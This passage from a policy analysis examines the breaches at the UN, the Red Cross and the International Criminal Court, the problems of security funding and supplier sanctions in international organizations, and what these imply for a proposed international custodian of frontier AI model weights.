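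Williams thought the break-in looked like espionage, because the intruders had infected relatively few machines and seemed to have chosen them for a purpose. Suiche thought it was unclear from the report whether they had targeted the UN or scanned the internet for vulnerable SharePoint servers. Both could be right, since the intruders might have found the server in a scan and only then realized whose it was. The report mentioned internet addresses in Romania, but hackers often rent servers abroad, so these are weak evidence of who the intruders were. The UN said it could not identify them.

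Williams's view is the more worrying for a custodian of AI weights, because if hackers below the top rank could compromise three of the UN's directories, the best hackers could presumably have done so easily.

### What the human rights office could know

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviews victims and witnesses of abuses, often committed by their own governments, so those governments would value a list of its sources. OHCHR (2020) said that the hackers had entered only development servers, where programmers test new software with dummy data, and had obtained the user IDs of staff and devices but no passwords or sensitive information. Its spokesman, Rupert Colville, said that "nothing confidential was compromised".

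This may well be true, but the office also said that the development servers were not connected to its regular systems, which is puzzling because the hackers had got into its staff directory too. The servers must have been linked to those systems somehow, perhaps because programmers logged in to them with their normal accounts. A staff directory also has some value to a spy, who can use it to write convincing phishing emails.

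At the UN's noon briefing on 29 January 2020, Dujarric described the affected Geneva server as part of a development environment with "non-sensitive test data" from two development servers (United Nations, *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*). He was answering a question about humanitarian and human rights data, so he may not have meant the whole attack. If he did, his description is inconsistent with the 36 or more compromised servers in Geneva and with his own statement to reporters that the attack was serious. He also called the attack "not a landmark event", but RFE/RL's *UN Confirms Cyberattack At Geneva, Vienna Offices In 2019* reports that The New Humanitarian considered it one of the largest known to have hit the UN.

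Ian Richards, president of the UN's staff council, doubted that anyone could know what the hackers had taken, and asked whether employees should start keeping their information outside UN systems. The Associated Press said that human rights staff who interview witnesses and the office of the UN's special envoy for Syria had particular reason to worry. Richards's doubts seem better founded than the human rights office's assurances, unless the office had logs that the intruders could not reach.

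### Five months of silence

The UN told its IT teams and the heads of the Geneva and Vienna offices about the break-in, but not most of the staff. It told employees to change their passwords but not why. Richards recalled only an email on 26 September about "infrastructure maintenance work", according to a later version of the Associated Press story, paNOW's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (2020). The public learned of the break-in when The New Humanitarian published its story on 29 January 2020, 152 days after the discovery.

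Dujarric told The New Humanitarian that the two offices had decided not to disclose the breach because they could not determine "the exact nature and scope of the incident". When a reporter at the briefing asked about a cover-up, he replied that "people who needed to be notified were notified".

A short silence can be reasonable, because intruders who learn of their discovery may destroy evidence or hide more deeply, but that would hardly justify five months, and the UN did not give it as its reason. Not knowing what the hackers had taken was, if anything, a reason to warn more people. Peter Micek, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, argued that the UN should have told staff what to look out for, including phishing. Sean McDonald, another lawyer who reviewed the report, told The New Humanitarian that the UN had either misjudged how serious the break-in was or handled it irresponsibly,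 as SecureWorld (2020) reports.

A company in Vienna would have had to report a breach like this. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally requires organizations to report a breach of personal data to the national regulator within 72 hours, even if they don't yet know its full scope. They can add details later. They must also inform the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. The UN's immunity freed its Vienna office from these duties. Immunity made less difference in Geneva, because Swiss law had no general duty to report breaches until 2023.

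The UN could have told its staff anyway. The ICRC has similar immunities, and it promptly announced the theft of its data in 2022. States could write a duty to notify into a custodian's founding treaty and give outside auditors access to its logs. But members could enforce that duty only for break-ins they knew about, and in the UN's case the facts came out only through a leak. A custodian's managers might be even more tempted than the UN's to keep quiet, because news of stolen weights could persuade developers to stop depositing models.

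### The Umoja break-in of 2021

In April 2021 hackers got into the UN's network again, by an even simpler route. *United Nations' Computers Breached by Hackers Earlier This Year* (Turton and Mehrotra, 2021) reports that the hackers probably bought an employee's username and password on the dark web. The log-in was for Umoja, the UN's internal management software. Criminals were selling UN log-ins together with dozens from other organizations for $1,000.

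The Umoja account did not use two-factor authentication, which requires something besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. According to Resecurity, the security company that reported the breach to the UN, the hackers moved from Umoja deeper into the network, mapped it and tried to take over 53 accounts. In July the UN moved Umoja to a Microsoft cloud service that offers two-factor authentication.

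The hackers in this intrusion logged in with a valid password, so patching would not have stopped them. Two-factor authentication on staff accounts would probably not have prevented the 2019 intrusion. In both cases, though, the intruders started with one minor system and moved on to others.

Resecurity dated the first known access to 5 April and found the hackers still active on 7 August, 124 days later. That span may overstate the dwell time, meaning how long the hackers went undetected, because the UN says it had noticed the breach before the company told it. Dujarric confirmed in the UN's *Note to Correspondents* that further attacks linked to the first had followed. If both accounts are right, the UN knew about the hackers for some time but failed to keep them out.

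The two sides also disagreed about what was stolen. UN officials told Resecurity that the hackers had only taken screenshots. Resecurity's chief executive, Gene Yoo, says he sent them proof of stolen data and they then stopped replying. His company sells security services and benefits from the publicity, but the UN has not published evidence to settle the matter. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *UN data breach (2021)*, it remains unclear whether the hackers were criminals or worked for a state. The UN confirmed the breach on 9 September 2021, after Bloomberg reported it.

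## Targeted theft despite encryption: the Red Cross, 2021–2022

Two months after the UN confirmed the Umoja breach, hackers broke into ICRC servers. The servers held the records of Restoring Family Links, a programme that searches for people who have lost contact with their relatives through war, disaster or migration. The ICRC had encrypted these records, but the hackers still accessed them.

Most of what outsiders know comes from ICRC (2022), a question-and-answer page that the organization last updated on 24 June 2022. It is a victim's account, but it is more candid than the UN's statements about 2019, and in it the ICRC admits the mistake that let the hackers in.

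### A hole in the log-in tool

The hackers entered on 9 November 2021 through ADSelfService Plus, a program from Zoho's ManageEngine brand that employees use to reset forgotten passwords and log in to several systems at once. Because the program must be able to change passwords in Active Directory, an intruder who takes it over is much closer to controlling administrators' accounts than one who takes over an ordinary web server.

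The flaw (CVE-2021-40539) let an attacker skip the log-in by writing a web address in a roundabout form that the program's security check did not recognize. *APT Actors Exploiting Newly Identified Vulnerability in ManageEngine ADSelfService Plus* (2021), a joint warning by the US cyber-defence agency CISA, the FBI and the Coast Guard, describes what attackers did next in such break-ins. They uploaded a web shell disguised as a security certificate, tried to reach the domain controller and copied its database of accounts and scrambled passwords. They also ran scripts to hide how they had got in. The ICRC has not said how many of these steps its intruders took.

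CISA and ManageEngine's *Emergency assistance for ADSelfService Plus vulnerability (CVE-2021-40539)* (2021) both say Zoho released the fix on 6 September 2021, which makes the patch gap 64 days. Another ManageEngine page dates the release to 7 September, which would make it 63. Either figure is about half the UN's gap in 2019, counted from Microsoft's fuller fix.

The ICRC had plenty of warning. On 7 September, CISA's *Zoho Releases Security Update for ADSelfService Plus* (2021) reported that hackers were already exploiting the flaw and urged users to make sure the program was not directly accessible from the internet. The joint warning followed on 16 September, 54 days before the break-in. Working attack code was public by about then, according to the security newsletter Risky Biz.

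In its defence, the ICRC says it installs tens of thousands of patches a year. That volume explains how one could be missed, but very few of those patches can have been for a log-in flaw that the FBI was warning about. A better defence is that official deadlines were not much tighter. NIST's *CVE-2021-40539*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, shows that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited ones on 3 November and set a 17 November deadline for fixing it. A US federal agency could have left its systems unpatched on 9 November and still met that deadline.

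Hackers had been using the flaw since August, before Zoho had a fix, so even an organization that patched on the first day could already have had an intruder. A custodian of AI weights would need to patch within days and also check whether anyone had got in beforehand.

### Code written for particular machines

The ICRC's best evidence that it was targeted specifically is code the hackers wrote to run only on its servers. The code referred to the servers' MAC address, a number that identifies a machine's network card. Attackers sometimes restrict their tools this way so that security researchers who obtain a copy cannot easily run and study it.

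A MAC address does not normally travel beyond the local network, so the hackers probably learned it after getting inside. If so, the code shows that they were targeting those servers by the time they wrote it, but not that they had set out to attack the ICRC. They could have found the ICRC in a scan for the Zoho flaw, as the UN's intruders may have found its SharePoint server. That possibility should not reassure a custodian much, because hackers who stumbled on frontier AI weights would surely stay too.

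The hackers had also built most of their malicious files to get past the anti-malware program on the servers. Such programs detect malware largely by comparing files with known examples, so they can miss a new or carefully disguised file. The program still blocked some of the hackers' files, but the ICRC does not say when or whether anyone followed up. Blocked malware on a server holding detainees' names should prompt a search for files the program missed.

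According to the ICRC, the hackers used tools that were not publicly available and are mainly used by "advanced persistent threat" groups, skilled intruders who usually work for a state. Like the UN, the ICRC had a reason to make its attacker sound formidable, but its claim is more convincing than the UN's because it gave specific evidence. That evidence concerns what the hackers did once inside, and they got in through a flaw that much less skilled people could have used.

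### Why encryption did not stop them

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Red Cross caseworkers in many countries need to read the tracing records every day, so a system of this kind has to decrypt a record whenever someone with a valid log-in opens it. A thief using a caseworker's log-in could therefore read the records too.

By the ICRC's account, the hackers' tools let them pose as legitimate users or administrators, which gave them access to the data even though it was encrypted. The ICRC keeps the design of its systems secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hackers obtained the keys or had the system decrypt the records, but neither would have required breaking the encryption.

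Encryption protects stored data only while an intruder cannot use the keys, and an intruder who can make the system decrypt data is using the keys even without seeing them. The ICRC's encryption was still useful against simpler thefts. An outside company in Switzerland hosted the servers, and if one of its employees had stolen a disk, the data on it would probably have been unreadable.

A custodian running a live service would have the same difficulty as the ICRC, because the chips need decrypted weights to run the model. Anyone with full control of those machines could probably copy the weights. But the custodian would have one advantage over the ICRC, whose caseworkers must see the records themselves. A model's users need only its answers, so the custodian could bar every ordinary account from the weights file, leaving administrators' accounts as the weak point. A thief with a user's log-in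 could then query the model but not copy it.

The key to a file in cold storage can stay offline or be divided among several holders, so intruders who spent weeks in the network might steal the file but be unable to read it.

### Seventy days inside

The ICRC confirmed the break-in on 18 January 2022, 70 days after the hackers got in. A security company working for the ICRC had noticed something odd on the servers a little earlier, so the hackers went unnoticed for slightly less than 70 days. They presumably kept their access until the ICRC took the servers offline.

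New endpoint detection and response (EDR) software revealed the attackers. An EDR program records what other programs do on each machine, such as which files they open and where they send data, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks suspicious. It can therefore catch previously unknown malware. The ICRC was installing EDR under a security programme it had launched in February 2021, and says it detected the intrusion only once the software was in place.

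The ICRC detected the breach after 70 days, and points out that organizations took an average of 212 days in 2021, according to IBM. For AI weights, however, the time it takes to copy the file matters more, and an intruder would need far less than 70 days. The date of discovery also depended on when the ICRC installed EDR. If EDR had been running by October, the ICRC might have caught the hackers within days, and if the programme had slipped by six months, they might have stayed until the summer. A custodian would need this kind of monitoring in place before the first weights arrived.

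The ICRC also says that segmentation, the division of a network into parts with barriers between them, kept the hackers out of its other servers. No outsider has publicly confirmed this, but if true, it is a much better result than the UN's in 2019. But the barriers did not protect the servers that the hackers evidently wanted most. Segmentation would have helped more if it had separated the tracing records from the vulnerable log-in tool.

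### Half a million people's records

The records concerned more than 515,000 people and came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, according to the ICRC's announcement, *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). They included the names, locations and contact details of missing people, their families and people in detention. A government could use such a list to find the relatives of someone who had fled. The ICRC presumes the hackers copied the data, because they had the access to do so.

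The ICRC had to shut down the systems behind a programme that reunited an average of 12 missing people with their families every day. A month later, staff were still tracing people at a minimal level with simple spreadsheets, according to PortSwigger's *Red Cross servers were hacked via unpatched ManageEngine flaw* (2022). The hackers had not deleted anything, so the ICRC could restore the full service.

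The ICRC went public the day after it confirmed the breach, whereas the UN had kept quiet for five months in 2019. In its haste, the ICRC first said that the hackers had attacked the hosting company, which it later corrected. The early warning seems worth that mistake. The ICRC also set out to inform the people in the records by phone and letter, and in some cases by sending staff to remote communities.

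To the ICRC's knowledge, nobody has published or traded the data, and it says it received no ransom demand. However, Krebs on Security (2022), a blog by an American journalist, reported that on the day of the announcement someone calling themselves "Sheriff" offered Red Cross data for sale on a criminal forum and suggested that the ICRC had been asked for a ransom. The advertisement may have been genuine, but anyone who had read the news that day could have written it.

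No one has established who the hackers were. The Record's *Red Cross blames hack on Zoho vulnerability, suspects APT attack* notes that Palo Alto Networks had linked other attacks through the same flaw to APT27, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company had also blamed APT27, or Emissary Panda, for attacks through the SharePoint flaw. But attack code for the Zoho flaw had been public for almost two months, so its use is weak evidence of who was responsible.

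The ICRC refuses to speculate about who carried out the attack. Its official Massimo Marelli told Devex, in *ICRC says hack was state-like in nature*, that it feared being dragged into "a political exercise". The ICRC depends on governments to let it visit their prisoners, so it could lose access if it accused one of them. An international body holding AI weights would have much the same reason to stay silent if it suspected one of its own members.

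### Rebuilding, and asking states for restraint

The ICRC relaunched the tracing systems only after they had passed a penetration test, in which outside specialists tried to break into them. It also added two-factor authentication and better threat detection. Later in 2022 it opened what it calls a delegation for cyberspace, which Rodenhäuser, Pelucchi and De France describe as a secure place to research and develop new protections.

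The ICRC also asked governments to leave humanitarian data alone. It made this request to a UN working group on information security in 2022, in *Humanitarian data and digital infrastructures must be protected against digital threats*. The same year, the wider International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement prepared a resolution on the subject. The resolution's background paper, *Safeguarding Humanitarian Data* (2022), called for a firm consensus that nobody may breach such data. The US State Department, in a rare statement on a hack of this kind, called the attack "a dangerous development".

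States have since agreed to something similar. In October 2024, a conference of the Red Cross movement and the 196 parties to the Geneva Conventions adopted a resolution by consensus. It calls on parties to armed conflicts to protect humanitarian personnel and objects, including in their digital activities. D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC on law and technology, argue that breaking into ICRC databases already violates the laws of war. The ICRC was still pressing states on this at the UN in July 2026, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

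These appeals have had no obvious effect on hackers. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that in May 2026 someone hacked the UN's World Food Programme and exposed sensitive data on about 600,000 households in Gaza. A rule against stealing data is also hard to enforce when nobody can identify the thief. The ICRC can at least appeal to the Geneva Conventions. States that set up a custodian for AI weights would have to negotiate a new ban on stealing them, and some of those states would want the weights for themselves.

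### The digital emblem

A red cross on a hospital roof marks the building as protected under the laws of war. Since 2020 the ICRC has been working on a digital equivalent for the computers of hospitals and humanitarian organizations. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organization chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, a cryptographic signature that a hacker, or a hacker's software, can check before attacking.

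Hackers must be able to check for the emblem without revealing themselves, since otherwise few would look. The authority responsible for a hospital or aid agency could decide when and where to display it, without a central body approving each use. D'Cunha and Vignati stress that the emblem is "not a cybersecurity tool". It would not block attackers, and would deter only those who wanted to obey the law or feared the consequences of breaking it.

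The emblem is still a prototype. Several national societies have tested it, and on 9 July 2026 the ICRC launched a second phase of testing and refinement that will take several years. Switzerland, Microsoft and the Saudi government were among the partners in the launch, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The emblem's cost is unknown, and La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that it is also undecided who could certify a humanitarian body.

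The technical standards are behind schedule. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. Its timetable called for a final round of comments on the requirements that November, followed by an architecture and then a protocol. In July 2026 the group was still revising the requirements, its only official document, according to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. States would also have to write the emblem into the laws of war, either by amending an annex to a 1977 protocol or by negotiating a new one.

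SecurityWeek reported in 2022 that critics worried the emblem would point attackers to poorly defended targets or let hackers disguise their own operations. The ICRC concluded that year that the benefits outweighed these risks. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some might have had similar fears about marking ambulances in 1864, but that the marking had protected the ambulances.

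The comparison with ambulances works better for sabotage than for theft. Soldiers who fire on an ambulance usually do it in view of others, and their commanders may be held responsible. A spy who copies a database hopes nobody will find out, so the emblem gives him little reason to stop and could help him find his target. An emblem would probably have made no difference to the hackers of 2021, who knew the ICRC's servers well enough to write code for them.

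## Attack through staff and suppliers: the International Criminal Court

Installing a patch in time would probably have kept the intruders out of the UN and the ICRC, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) has faced threats that patching can't prevent. A Russian intelligence officer nearly joined its staff in 2022, and in 2025 its chief prosecutor lost an email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Hackers also attacked the court's network in 2023 and 2025, and the court has revealed little about how they did it.

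The court prosecutes individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Like the OPCW, it is based in The Hague and answers to its member states. Neither the United States nor Russia is a member of the court. Its roughly 900 staff handle evidence against governments and the names of witnesses who may be in danger. Since 2022 the court has been investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine.

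### An intern with a real passport

The Dutch civilian intelligence service announced in June 2022 that it had kept a GRU officer out of the court (AIVD, 2022). The officer, Sergey Cherkasov, posed as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira. He arrived in the Netherlands in early April to begin an internship at the court. Dutch officials refused him entry and put him on the first flight back to Brazil, where the police arrested him.

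The AIVD describes Cherkasov as an "illegal", a spy who lives for years under a false identity with no visible tie to his own government. Unlike the GRU team that targeted the OPCW, he had no Russian diplomatic passport or embassy escort to draw attention to him.

An FBI agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov* describes how Cherkasov built his cover as Ferreira. It started with a Brazilian birth certificate, dated October 2009, that named a real Brazilian woman as Ferreira's mother. She died a few months later, and a close relative knew of no child. Cherkasov first entered Brazil on his Russian passport in June 2010. By the end of September he had Brazilian identity papers, which he then used to get a Brazilian passport.

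The passport was therefore genuine in the sense that Brazil had issued it. An employer who asked the Brazilian authorities about it would presumably have been told it was valid. The false information was in the birth certificate on which the passport was based, and exposing it would have meant tracing a dead woman's family.

Under this false identity, he took a master's degree in Washington between 2018 and 2020, which cost more than $119,500. He then applied for jobs at the UN, the court, American think tanks and companies whose work required a security clearance. He kept a five-page summary of his invented life to memorize. It explained, for example, that he could not stand fish because of the smell from the port near his childhood home. The AIVD released a written version of the cover story with its *Cover identity of Russian intelligence officer* (2022).

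In a draft message to his superiors in March 2022, Cherkasov reported that he had "[p]assed the security checks of ICC". He was to spend six months as an unpaid junior analyst in the section for preliminary examinations, which help prosecutors decide whether to open a full investigation. He may have been boasting about the checks, but the court had not detected him by the time he flew to The Hague to start work. The court later called the attempt "almost successful" (ICC, 2023).

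An unpaid post suits a spy because an intelligence service can cover the living expenses. Cherkasov could ask his service to send money by courier, while few honest applicants can afford six months in The Hague without a salary.

No American court has tried the case, so the affidavit's claims remain allegations. But Cherkasov almost certainly used a false identity. Russia confirmed his real name and citizenship to Brazil and asked for his extradition as a drug trafficker, a charge for which the FBI says it has no evidence. A Brazilian court convicted him of fraud in July 2022 and sentenced him to 15 years. The claim that he worked for the GRU rests mainly on Dutch intelligence and on the messages and payment records in the affidavit, although the affidavit refers only to Russian intelligence in general.

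### What an intern could reach, and who could have checked him

According to the AIVD, the internship would have given Cherkasov access to the court's building and systems. He could have collected information, looked for colleagues to recruit and arranged access to its digital systems. He might also have been able to influence the court's cases. Neither the AIVD nor the court has said which files an intern could open.

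Even an intern can skip the hardest part of a break-in because he receives a valid account on his first day, whereas the UN's intruders had to find a vulnerable server and work their way towards the staff directory. He can also learn which employees run the important servers and whether any of them are unhappy or short of money. He could plug a small device into a network socket, which would serve the same purpose as the antenna in the Citroën, but from inside the building.

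The court could have checked Cherkasov's passport and called his university, and both checks would have supported his story. Only states could investigate much further. Brazil had the birth and death records and a record of Cherkasov's earlier entries on a Russian passport, and the Dutch services had their own and their partners' intelligence. The AIVD has not said what exposed him.

The Dutch could act on what they knew because Cherkasov had to cross their border to start work. If the court had let him work remotely from Brazil, it would have had to rely on Brazil to stop him, or on a warning from the Dutch. A custodian of AI weights that let engineers around the world work from home would also lose the protection of a border check.

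Such a custodian would need engineers from many countries, partly because few people have the skills and partly because member states would expect it to hire their nationals. Barring applicants from hostile states would not have stopped Cherkasov. The AIVD points out that illegals pose as foreigners to get information that a Russian could not obtain. Such a ban might therefore exclude honest engineers and still let in a trained spy.

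The custodian could ask each applicant's government for a security clearance, as bodies that guard secret technology do, but that government might want the weights. It could then clear its own agent, who would not need a false name. The safest assumption is that somebody on the staff works for a foreign intelligence service, so no employee, however senior, should be able to copy the weights alone.

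### Two attacks with few details

In mid-September 2023 the court's monitoring system detected an intrusion. Steinbrecher's *ICC data breach (2023)* dates the court's first public statement to 19 September, within days of the discovery. A month later the court said the evidence pointed to a targeted and sophisticated attack "with the objective of espionage". Dutch officials and outside experts had helped it respond, and Dutch law enforcement had opened a criminal investigation. The court said it could not confirm who was responsible.

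The Court did not explain how the hackers had got in or how long they had been in its systems. It also did not disclose whether they had stolen anything sensitive, according to Rappler's *War crimes tribunal says September cyberattack was spying attempt* (2023). The Court promised to contact people directly if it found that their data had been compromised.

Without knowing how the attackers got in, outsiders cannot tell whether a patch, a stronger log-in or better vetting would have stopped them. There is no public evidence that Cherkasov was involved. He had been turned away 17 months earlier and was in a Brazilian prison in March 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National “Illegal” Charged with Acting as Agent* (2023). The court did mention the would-be intern in the same statement, along with daily attempts to disrupt its systems and criminal proceedings against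 its judges and prosecutor.

The second attack came in late June 2025. ICC (2025) called it "new, sophisticated and targeted" and said the court had quickly discovered and contained it. AFP's *'Targeted, sophisticated' cyberattack hits ICC* (2025) reports that a spokesman could not be more precise about the timing. SC Media's *ICC mitigating impact of cyberattack* says the court gave no details of the attackers' intent or the effect on confidential data. NATO leaders met in The Hague that week, which may be a coincidence.

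The court described this attack as the second "of this type", which hints at espionage. Its claim that it discovered the attack quickly is hard to assess because the court did not say when the hackers entered. Even an organization that contains an intrusion within an hour of the alarm may have had hackers in its network for months.

The court was much more forthcoming than the UN had been in 2019, and it had reasons to withhold details, including its witnesses' safety and the Dutch investigation. But a developer deciding whether to deposit weights with a custodian would want to know how the attackers got in, how long they stayed and whether they took anything. A custodian might promise to tell its members in confidence, but some of those members might have been behind the attack.

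Steinbrecher also quotes the view that leaking the court's confidential information might obstruct justice, in which case the court could prosecute the offenders itself. A custodian of AI weights could not prosecute offenders unless states gave it that power.

### The prosecutor's email

In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an order that led to sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison.

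*Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported in May 2025, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked, although Britain is a member of the court.

Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, published by heise online, reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists. This is compatible with the staff's account, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his. But Microsoft's statement does not say who disconnected him.

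Later accounts have not settled the question. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies. Microsoft then told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologized for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked to correct it, but still maintained that the court decided who had access.

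Who closed Khan's email account may matter less than the argument suggests, because either way he lost access as a result of an order signed in Washington. A cloud email account is an entry in a directory on the provider's computers, and both the customer's administrators and the provider can disable it. Microsoft faced penalties under American law if it kept serving Khan. If the court's own staff closed the account, they probably wanted to spare Microsoft the choice between cutting him off and risking those penalties, or to protect the service for everyone else.

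The court's immunity from search and seizure did not help when a supplier could not lawfully serve one of its officials. Fortune reports that Smith has promised Microsoft would contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The company might still have to stop the service during the case, and the promise does not clearly cover sanctions on a single customer or official.

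### Leaving Microsoft

In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, according to the technology news site The Stack. ZenDiS, a company that DW describes as wholly owned by the German government, maintains openDesk, which combines at least nine open-source programs. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, confirmed that the court was about to sign a contract, according to osna.fm's *ICC Seeks Tech Independence, Switching to German Software*. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) put the number of workstations at about 1,800.

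By late September 2026 the court no longer used Microsoft's software and was preparing for further American sanctions, according to a report by the Dutch news agency ANP, published by Nieuws.nl as *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* says instead that Microsoft ended the relationship, but this account comes from the Russian state agency TASS, quoting a defence lawyer at the court. ANP's account fits better with the previous year's plans.

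Aliyeva also cites reports by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal that Washington had prepared sanctions on the whole court. Under these sanctions, American companies would need the US Treasury's permission to supply it with goods or services, and most transactions would have to end after six or seven months. In an interview that month for *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggested that Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot". If he is right, a custodian of AI weights that annoyed the American government could expect similar treatment.

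OpenDesk replaces the court's American supplier with a German one, ZenDiS, which changes whose law applies. The court benefits more from being able to run its own copy of the software. If ZenDiS withdrew, that copy would keep working, and the court could hire someone else to maintain it.

But European suppliers can withdraw too. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, ended its contracts with the court because of the threat of American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), a Russian trade report. Sanctions could hurt a Dutch company that has American customers, uses American software or needs a bank that deals in dollars. Gert-Jan Knops, the defence lawyer quoted by TASS, warned that protective measures by the European Union might not remove these risks.

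Changing suppliers can also weaken security for a while. The court had to move its staff to unfamiliar software after two attacks in two years, and now has to keep several separate programs up to date. The UN, by contrast, moved Umoja to Microsoft's cloud in 2021, partly to get two-factor authentication. A custodian might have to choose between the supplier with the best defences and one whose service a foreign government could not easily cut off.

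The court's draft 2027 budget includes more than €1 million to keep its IT running, partly by moving to services outside American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), which again relies on TASS. The Netherlands, the court's host state, is moving more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* reports that the Dutch government expects the first stable version of its own replacement system at the end of 2027.

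### Engineers from many countries, chips from few

A custodian running a live service would find it harder to replace its chips than its office software. The leading AI chips come mostly from American designers, especially Nvidia, which also supplies much of the software for running models on them. China makes alternatives, but buying them would expose the custodian to the Chinese government's export decisions instead.

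If the custodian owned its chips, a cut-off would take effect gradually, because chips do not normally need the maker's permission to keep working. The custodian could not replace failed chips or call the maker's engineers. It might also stop receiving security updates, so any flaw discovered afterwards would stay unpatched until the sanctions ended, possibly for years. If the custodian rented its chips from an American cloud company, it could lose the whole service in a day.

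Sanctions could also drive away the court's staff. Quell reports that the court's lawyers told its American employees they risked arrest if they went home, and that six senior officials left over concerns about sanctions. One American prosecutor, Eric Iverson, was investigating genocide in Sudan, a case unrelated to Israel. His lawyer said he could not perform basic legal tasks, and he had to sue the US government for temporary protection. Other Americans at the court would have had to bring their own cases.

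Many of the engineers best qualified to run a frontier model are American or work for American companies. A custodian that suddenly lost them would have to change every password and key they held while training replacements, and would be more vulnerable to intruders during that time.

This is a problem for a custodian meant to protect its members from a repeat of June 2026, because the government most likely to cut off access could also cut off the custodian's suppliers. Before relying on the custodian, members could ask how long it would last if every American supplier and employee left on the same day. Encrypted weights in cold storage might survive for years on a few drives, but a live service would last only as long as it had spare chips and people who knew how to run them.

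## How international organizations fund, staff and govern their security

In 2020, a year after hackers spent weeks in the UN's Geneva and Vienna networks, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, began to examine how organizations across the UN system protected their computers. These include the UN itself, programmes such as the UN Development Programme (UNDP), and specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), each with its own head and governing body. Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy (2021), in *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations*, reported that every organization had experienced some form of cyberattack, and traced much of the weakness they found to money, staffing and divided authority. A new organization could easily inherit these problems.

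### What the organizations told the inspectors

The unit oversees 28 organizations, of which 27 took part. The three inspectors sent two questionnaires and conducted 45 interviews, all by video because of the pandemic. They did not test any networks, so their findings depend largely on what officials knew, and were willing to admit, up to May 2021.

Those officials had reasons to play down attacks. Many feared that a written account of their weaknesses would help hackers, and organizations that depend on donors do not like to report failures. The officials mostly described the harm from past incidents as minor or insignificant, and none described it as severe. Eleven organizations reported a major attack that had affected their operations, but the true number was higher, because Flores Callejas and colleagues knew of others that did not report major attacks that were already public.

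Answers about funding were probably biased in the opposite direction, since an IT department that wants a bigger budget has an incentive to say it is short of funds. The staffing figures are more reliable than either kind of answer, because respondents are unlikely to be mistaken about whether their organization employs a full-time security officer.

### What members pay, and what they know

Member states approve each organization's budget, but in 2021 only a minority of the organizations reported regularly to their governing bodies on security, and few had decided in advance when to tell members about an attack. Most of those that did involve members in security had started only after a serious attack. Members who hear of no attacks have little reason to vote for more security funding, and without that funding the security team will detect fewer attacks to report.

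Members' stinginess is only part of the problem. Flores Callejas and colleagues found that members were generally willing to pay when managers presented a convincing plan with costs and goals, as at the UN refugee agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

The UN system's total spending on cybersecurity is unknown, because most organizations spread it across staff, equipment and software budgets and do not record it separately. One estimate, from a 2018 UN document, is that less than 1% of UN spending goes on IT and less than 1% of that on information security, compared with an industry average of about 7%. That would be less than $10,000 out of every $100 million, which is hard to believe. The OPCW, though a separate organization, added about 2% of its 2026 spending to its special security fund alone, a share some 200 times as large. The estimate probably missed a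 good deal of security work paid for under other headings. The inspectors concluded that a reliable total was close to impossible to establish and would be a poor measure of how well protected any organization was.

Most organizations said they had increased their security funding between 2015 and 2020, but this had not always brought more staff, and the vast majority still called limited resources an obstacle. One said its security costs had tripled in four years. Where members had frozen the overall budget, the extra money may have come from other IT work, such as replacing obsolete software, which is a security risk if left in use.

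One- or two-year budgets also cause trouble because they are too short for rebuilding a network and too slow for an emergency. WHO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) had special funds that could help. A custodian of AI weights would need a similar fund, with permission to spend it without waiting for its members to meet and vote, in case someone discovered a serious flaw in its chips.

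### Part-time guards and forgotten systems

At least 16 of the organizations had some dedicated security staff, though some had only one person, occasionally part-time. In 10 others, general IT officers handled security alongside their other duties. Four organizations had barely begun to set up a security function.

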